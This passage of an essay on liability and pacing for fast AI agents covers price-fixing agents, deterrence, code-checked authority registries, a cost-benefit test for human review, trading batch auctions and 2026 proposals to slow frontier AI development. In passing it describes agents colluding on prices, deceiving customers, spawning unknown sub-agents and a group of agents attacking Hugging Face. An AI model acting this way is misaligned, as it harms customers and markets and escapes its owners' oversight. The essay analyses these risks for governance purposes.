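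Those two statements can describe the same night, and a good lawyer will move quickly from the first to the second. The law may still be useful because the second gives the court something to examine. Both sides have to discuss what she knew about her agent, what limits it offered, and how much those limits would have cost.

### Crimes that no person chose

Criminal law is harder to apply, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. Blycha and colleagues list blackmail, insider trading and price-fixing among the unlawful methods that cooperating agents might use. Suppose two petrol stations let AI agents set their prices, and the agents exchange messages and agree to keep prices high. If the owners had made that agreement, it could have been a crime. But neither owner made it, and the agents cannot have a guilty mind in any sense that courts now recognise.

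What an owner has done depends on what was in her mind, and different crimes require different mental states.

| Mental state | What the owner did |
|---|---|
| Intention | Told her agent to fix prices with its rival |
| Knowledge | Read the messages and left the agent running |
| Recklessness | Knew that agents like hers often do this, and took the risk |
| Negligence | Never thought about it, though she should have |

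The agent's speed does not affect the responsibility of an owner who intended the result, because she formed that intention before the agent sent its first message. An owner who found out later also had time to choose, since she could have switched the agent off. The majority in Quoine took a trader's later knowledge into account for much the same reason.

An owner may prefer not to find out what her machine is doing. In Quoine, the Singapore Court of Appeal treated someone who shuts her eyes to the obvious as if she knew it. Lawyers call this "Nelsonian knowledge", after the admiral who put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal to withdraw. The judges were discussing contracts, but criminal courts have similar doctrines about wilful blindness. Those doctrines could apply to people like the participants in Köbis and colleagues' die experiment, who set a dial to "maximize profit"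 and let a machine lie for them.

Mance points out that English criminal courts first ask what a defendant knew, and then judge her honesty by ordinary standards rather than her own. So an owner who knew that her agent was deceiving customers could not defend herself by saying that she saw nothing dishonest in it.

This leaves cases in which nobody intended, knew or suspected anything. Convicting someone of an intentional crime would then be wrong, because it would brand her a criminal for a choice she never made. But a company could profit from such offences for years, as long as none of its employees looked closely.

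One answer is to make the earlier carelessness an offence. British companies can already be prosecuted for failing to prevent bribery by people who work for them, unless they had adequate procedures against it. A similar offence could cover companies that run agents without reasonable checks. Prosecutors would not have to find out who chose the act, because the crime would be failing to have those checks.

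### Can a penalty correct a machine?

Blycha and colleagues doubt that penalties after the event work properly on AI agents. They describe law as a loop in which a person knows something about the law, acts, suffers the consequences, and remembers them next time. For a child, the loop runs partly through a parent, who can keep up with what the child does. For a company, it runs through employees and directors, who can lose their jobs or face penalties themselves.

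They argue that, for an AI agent, the loop between legal consequences and later conduct stays open. The agent has no freedom or money to lose, and developers do not systematically retrain models on those consequences. The person responsible for the agent bears the penalty, but cannot supervise each act or pass on the lesson as fast as the agent works. A later sanction therefore has "no demonstrated effect" on the agent's next act.

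If the hardware owner's agent places a wrong order every three seconds, a court probably cannot stop the next one. But the law can still influence the owner, just as a speeding fine affects the driver, who can slow down, rather than the car. When the owner receives her bill for the pallets, she can set a spending cap that afternoon, which will change the agent's orders from then on.

A penalty can also work before anything has gone wrong. If the deployer knows in advance that she would have to pay, she has a reason to set the cap before the agent places its first order. She does not have to act quickly, and the agent does not have to fear the penalty. The company that Blycha and colleagues describe learns through its people in this way, and there is no obvious reason an agent's deployer could not do the same.

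Deterrence is unreliable, however. Knight's penalty in 2013 gave every large trading firm a reason to check its limits. Nine years later, Citigroup's London desk still lacked the limit that would have cancelled its trader's mistaken order. The threat of a penalty may do little if the managers who would have to act don't expect it to affect them.

A penalty does little if nobody can find the person responsible, or if she has no money. Blycha and colleagues worry particularly about agents that create further agents, because the person who launched the first may not know that the others exist. And if one act destroys something irreplaceable, learning from it won't bring that thing back. These problems are reasons to check an agent's acts in advance, in addition to imposing penalties.

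### Limits with legal force

Blycha and colleagues propose using the law to link each AI agent to a responsible person or company through a public register. The agent's contracts and permissions would be written in both ordinary language and code. Before each act that the rules cover, software would check the act against the code and allow it, block it or refer it to someone else. The responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

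One proposal uses the example of two payment agents, Alice at a bank and Bob at one of its corporate customers. Today, Bob's password-like keys show permission to connect to the bank's systems, but not what the company has authorised Bob to spend. That authority is recorded in documents that neither agent can read while working. Under the proposal, software would check Bob's authority before Alice paid.

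A clause limiting the hardware owner's agent to 300 orders a day would have blocked at least 4,500 of the 4,800 wrong orders. An ordinary spending cap could do that too, but the supplier could also check the clause and would know that the agent had no authority to place orders above the limit. The owner could then dispute the supplier's bill on the ground that the agent lacked authority, which is a much stronger argument than that she was asleep.

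American brokers already have to enforce some binding limits of this kind before each trade. Software can easily check whether an order exceeds a fixed limit, such as $500, but much of the law depends on words like "reasonable". It is harder for software to check whether a warning to a customer was adequate, and someone who writes code to decide that may get it wrong in a million cases at once.

Blycha and colleagues list drafting as one limit of their design. They also accept that it would reduce harm more as more companies joined, and that an unregistered agent would meet resistance only when it dealt with a registered one. They have begun testing the design in simulations but have reported no results so far, so its benefits are still unproven.

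A company should not be able to use the fact that its agent passed the check as a new excuse. If the company sets the agent's limit at a million orders a day, the software will allow the 4,800th pallet, but the company may still be negligent for choosing that limit.

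## Is there a duty to slow machines down?

A company that lets its agent place a million orders a day could also run it more slowly. If people cannot step in once a machine is running, perhaps they should not let it run so fast in the first place. As an argument, this goes:

1. It is wrong to expose other people to a serious risk that one can neither stop in time nor answer for.
2. Some machines act so fast that the people who run them expose others to such risks.
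3. The people who run a machine can usually choose how fast it works and how much it may do.
4. So they must slow the machine down or limit what it can do.

Premise 3 is true of most shops and banks, but less so of anyone defending against an attack, because the attacker sets the pace.

Premise 1 is more problematic. Read strictly, it applies to almost no one, because an operator who keeps good records can nearly always answer for what her machine did. If it instead condemned every serious risk that nobody can stop, it would forbid too much. A demolition engineer cannot halt an explosion after pressing the button, but she is justified in pressing it if the building has to come down and she has cleared the street. The premise should therefore say that imposing such a risk is wrong unless the operator has a good enough reason and takes proper care. Sometimes the reason is that a slower machine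 would do more harm.

### When waiting does the harm

Automatic emergency braking can fail if it has to wait for the driver's approval. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, and on a dry road it needs about 14 metres to stop once it brakes fully. If a child steps out 14 metres ahead, a car that brakes at once stops just in front of her. A car that first gives its driver a second to approve hits her at nearly 50 km/h. The system will sometimes brake for a plastic bag, and the car may be hit from behind. Its makers can reduce that risk by requiring better evidence before the car brakes hard, but asking the driver would take too long.

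Missile defence is harder because a mistake can kill many more people. Suppose an object will hit a city in 30 seconds and the defenders must fire within 10. A crew that takes 15 seconds to think has in effect decided not to fire. But if the object is an airliner, firing at once kills everyone aboard. Commanders can reduce this risk without slowing the system, for instance by closing the airspace beforehand or by letting the system fire on its own only at objects that fly faster than any airliner.

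Cyberattacks can also spread faster than people can respond. If the number of infected computers doubles every 30 seconds, one becomes 1,024 in five minutes. A program that disconnects infected computers without asking can therefore prevent a lot of damage. Staff can usually reconnect any it cut off by mistake, though even a brief disconnection is not always harmless, as happened with the hospital's heart monitors. The program should not wipe a computer's disk without asking, because nobody may be able to recover the data, and staff can take an hour to decide once the computer is offline.

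### What a delay is worth

These cases suggest a narrower duty to slow or limit a fast machine when this would prevent serious, irreversible harm, unless the delay would do comparable harm. The duty falls on the people who run the machine.

For a single act, waiting for a person to check is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *D*

Here *p* is the probability that the act is a mistake, *q* is the chance that the person would catch the mistake, *L* is the loss the mistake would cause, *r* is the share of that loss people could make good afterwards, and *D* is the expected loss from waiting. This is much like Judge Hand's formula for negligence, with delay as the precaution. The figures in the table are only illustrative.

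| Act | *p* | *q* | *L* | *r* | Waiting saves | Waiting costs | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order one pallet | 1% | 50% | $500 | 90% | $0.25 | $1 | No |
| Delete customer records | 1% | 50% | $100,000 | 0% | $500 | $1 | Yes |
| Disconnect an infected computer | 10% | 80% | $100 | 50% | $4 | $1,000 | No |
| Wipe it once it is offline | 10% | 80% | $5,000 | 0% | $400 | $20 | Yes |

Delaying a machine so that a person can review its decision is less useful when the person is unlikely to catch a mistake. A driver with one second to approve an emergency stop has almost no chance of judging it correctly, so the delay prevents almost no mistakes.

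The first row covers only a single order. After 50 identical orders in a few minutes, something has almost certainly gone wrong, so waiting becomes worthwhile.

The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses. If a firm saves $1,000 by acting quickly and strangers can expect to lose $900, the formula favours speed. The strangers could fairly object that none of the $1,000 goes to them. Harm to people who never accepted the risk should therefore count for more than the operator's lost profit.

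### Slowing everyone in a market

An emergency brake is useful because it acts faster than the danger develops. In financial markets, by contrast, much of the benefit of speed comes from being faster than other traders, so hardly anyone gains when they all speed up.

Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a dealer offers 10,000 shares at $10.00, and public news makes them worth $10.02. She tries to cancel her offer while nine rivals try to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, she loses the race nine times in ten, and each loss costs her $200. She will probably charge ordinary investors more to make up for it. She could buy a faster connection, but so could her rivals, and once they all have one, her chance of winning is back to one in ten. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives a privately built $300 million cable as an example of this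 spending.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions instead of trading continuously. An exchange would collect the orders that arrive within, say, a tenth of a second and match them at a single price, so arriving first within a batch would bring no advantage.

If one trader is a tenth of a millisecond faster than everyone else, her advantage matters only when news breaks so close to the end of a batch that her order gets in and theirs do not. With batches of 100 milliseconds, that happens about once in 1,000 times. If the dealer fails to cancel in time, the traders also have to outbid each other for the shares, which pushes the price towards $10.02 and leaves the dealer with most of the $200.

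The American stock exchange IEX slows trading in a different way, by delaying every incoming order by 350 microseconds. The delay does not change which trader's order arrives first, but it gives IEX time to act on its own price updates, which are not delayed. If an investor has told IEX to keep her offer in line with the best price elsewhere, the exchange can move the offer before a faster trader's order arrives. A dealer who sets a fixed price does not get this protection, because her cancellation is delayed too.

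According to Romero, defenders of high-speed trading say it makes markets more efficient and buying and selling easier. A pension fund would hardly notice a wait of a tenth of a second, but a dealer who has to make matching trades on two exchanges at once might find it risky. An exchange that introduced batches on its own might also lose customers to those that kept trading continuously.

Neither kind of delay gives a person time to supervise, since a tenth of a second is shorter than human reaction time. Slowing trade may still make a market more stable. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batch auctions would make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be available to absorb a sudden sale. They also pointed out that continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast.

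### Whoever slows down alone

Suppose two trading firms share profits of $10 million a year, and a faster connection costs $3 million. If neither buys one, each makes $5 million. If only one does, it takes all the profits and keeps $7 million after paying for the connection. If both do, each is left with $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by buying no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had bought.

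A firm that refused to buy would lose its $5 million to its rival, and investors would be no better off. So neither firm seems to have a duty to slow down by itself. But both can reasonably owe people their support for a rule that slows them both. If a firm lobbies against that rule, competition is a poor excuse for its speed.

Competition is also a poor excuse for not slowing down when doing so would protect someone even if rivals did not slow down. The excuse works only where someone else would do the same harm anyway. A lorry driver who keeps to the speed limit may lose business to rivals who ignore it. He still has to slow down near a school, because if he avoids hitting a child, a rival usually won't hit that child instead.

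### Developing AI more slowly

Slowing the development of AI is different from slowing a system that is already running. A developer could release one model in ten years that makes a thousand trades a second, or a new model every month that takes a minute over each step. Slowing a running system gives its operator seconds or hours to stop it, while slowing development gives people months or years to find out what new systems do, decide which limits they need, and pass laws.

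The two are connected because AI systems now do some of the research that produces their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could shorten the time between generations of models.

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people are responsible for technology's distant effects, including effects on future generations. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could make institutions face decades of technological change within a few years. If change came ten times as fast, a parliament that needs three years to pass a law would see thirty years of change before passing it.

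In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a slow-moving tree from *The Lord of the Rings*. He recalls that Treebeard takes a full day to say hello to another tree while an army is cutting down his forest.

### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building the most advanced AI models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as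 tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. Someone could therefore sign the letter without thinking that development should slow down yet.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons are that AI systems are increasingly building their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a badly behaved group of agents can do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

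His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one version in which a model that reached a certain level of capability could not advance further until its developer produced evidence that it was safe.

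Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it well. He says it would also give the public time to deliberate. The case for delay therefore depends on how people use the time, as does the case for an approval screen.

The principle about irreversible harm supports slowing down if Amodei is right about the risk. But delay can also do irreversible harm. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine, slowing AI down will mean some people die who would have lived. A year's delay loses roughly a year of such benefits, whereas a large enough catastrophe could wipe out many years of them. How these losses compare depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how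 much the delay would reduce that likelihood, and nobody can measure either well.

### Those who would go faster, and those who would stop

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. President Trump did not endorse it. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared the fears to other things he considers hoaxes and said that America was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way.

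If America really is far ahead, it may be able to slow down somewhat without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If American companies held back each new model for six months, their Chinese rivals would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use for research would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it. These are estimates about secretive companies, so they weaken Trump's objection but don't refute it.

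David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a different objection. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him telling the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He also suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

Sacks is right that a company can hold back its own dangerous model without a law. But rivals may need permission to slow down together, because competition law may forbid them to agree on how fast to improve their products. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) treat this as a practical legal risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, and NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Suspicion about the companies' motives is a good reason to check whether a proposed rule burdens small companies that pose little danger, but it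 does not show that the danger is imaginary.

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says the driver needs to stop, not just slow to 50. The comparison is persuasive if the edge may be anywhere, but less so if the driver can learn where it is by moving slowly, which is roughly what Amodei hopes.

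Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. His answer would show how much of his opposition is about competition and how much about the benefits he expects from AI.

### What has happened since

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor without human involvement.

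Anthropic adopted a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and its work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that the delay is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can therefore slow down somewhat on its own, though Anthropic chose how long to wait and can change its mind.

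In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off.

| Wait after each model | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 540 days |

The longer waits would total 12 to 18 months, within or close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could make a large difference. Anthropic's own wait adds up to less than three months, and the actual delay is shorter because its researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime. Two weeks may be long enough to discover that a new model is behaving badly, but it is too short for a legislature to respond.

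OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes shared safety standards and a limit on how capable AI should become relative to people. The limit applies to capability rather than speed, so even slow development could eventually exceed it.

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also signed an accord with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures could help people notice a dangerous model, but neither limits how fast a company may build its next model.

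Amodei also thinks that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company from liability. That seems especially right for a waiting period. If a developer finds a serious fault on the tenth day and carries on as planned on the fifteenth, it has waited as long as it promised but is still to blame for what follows.
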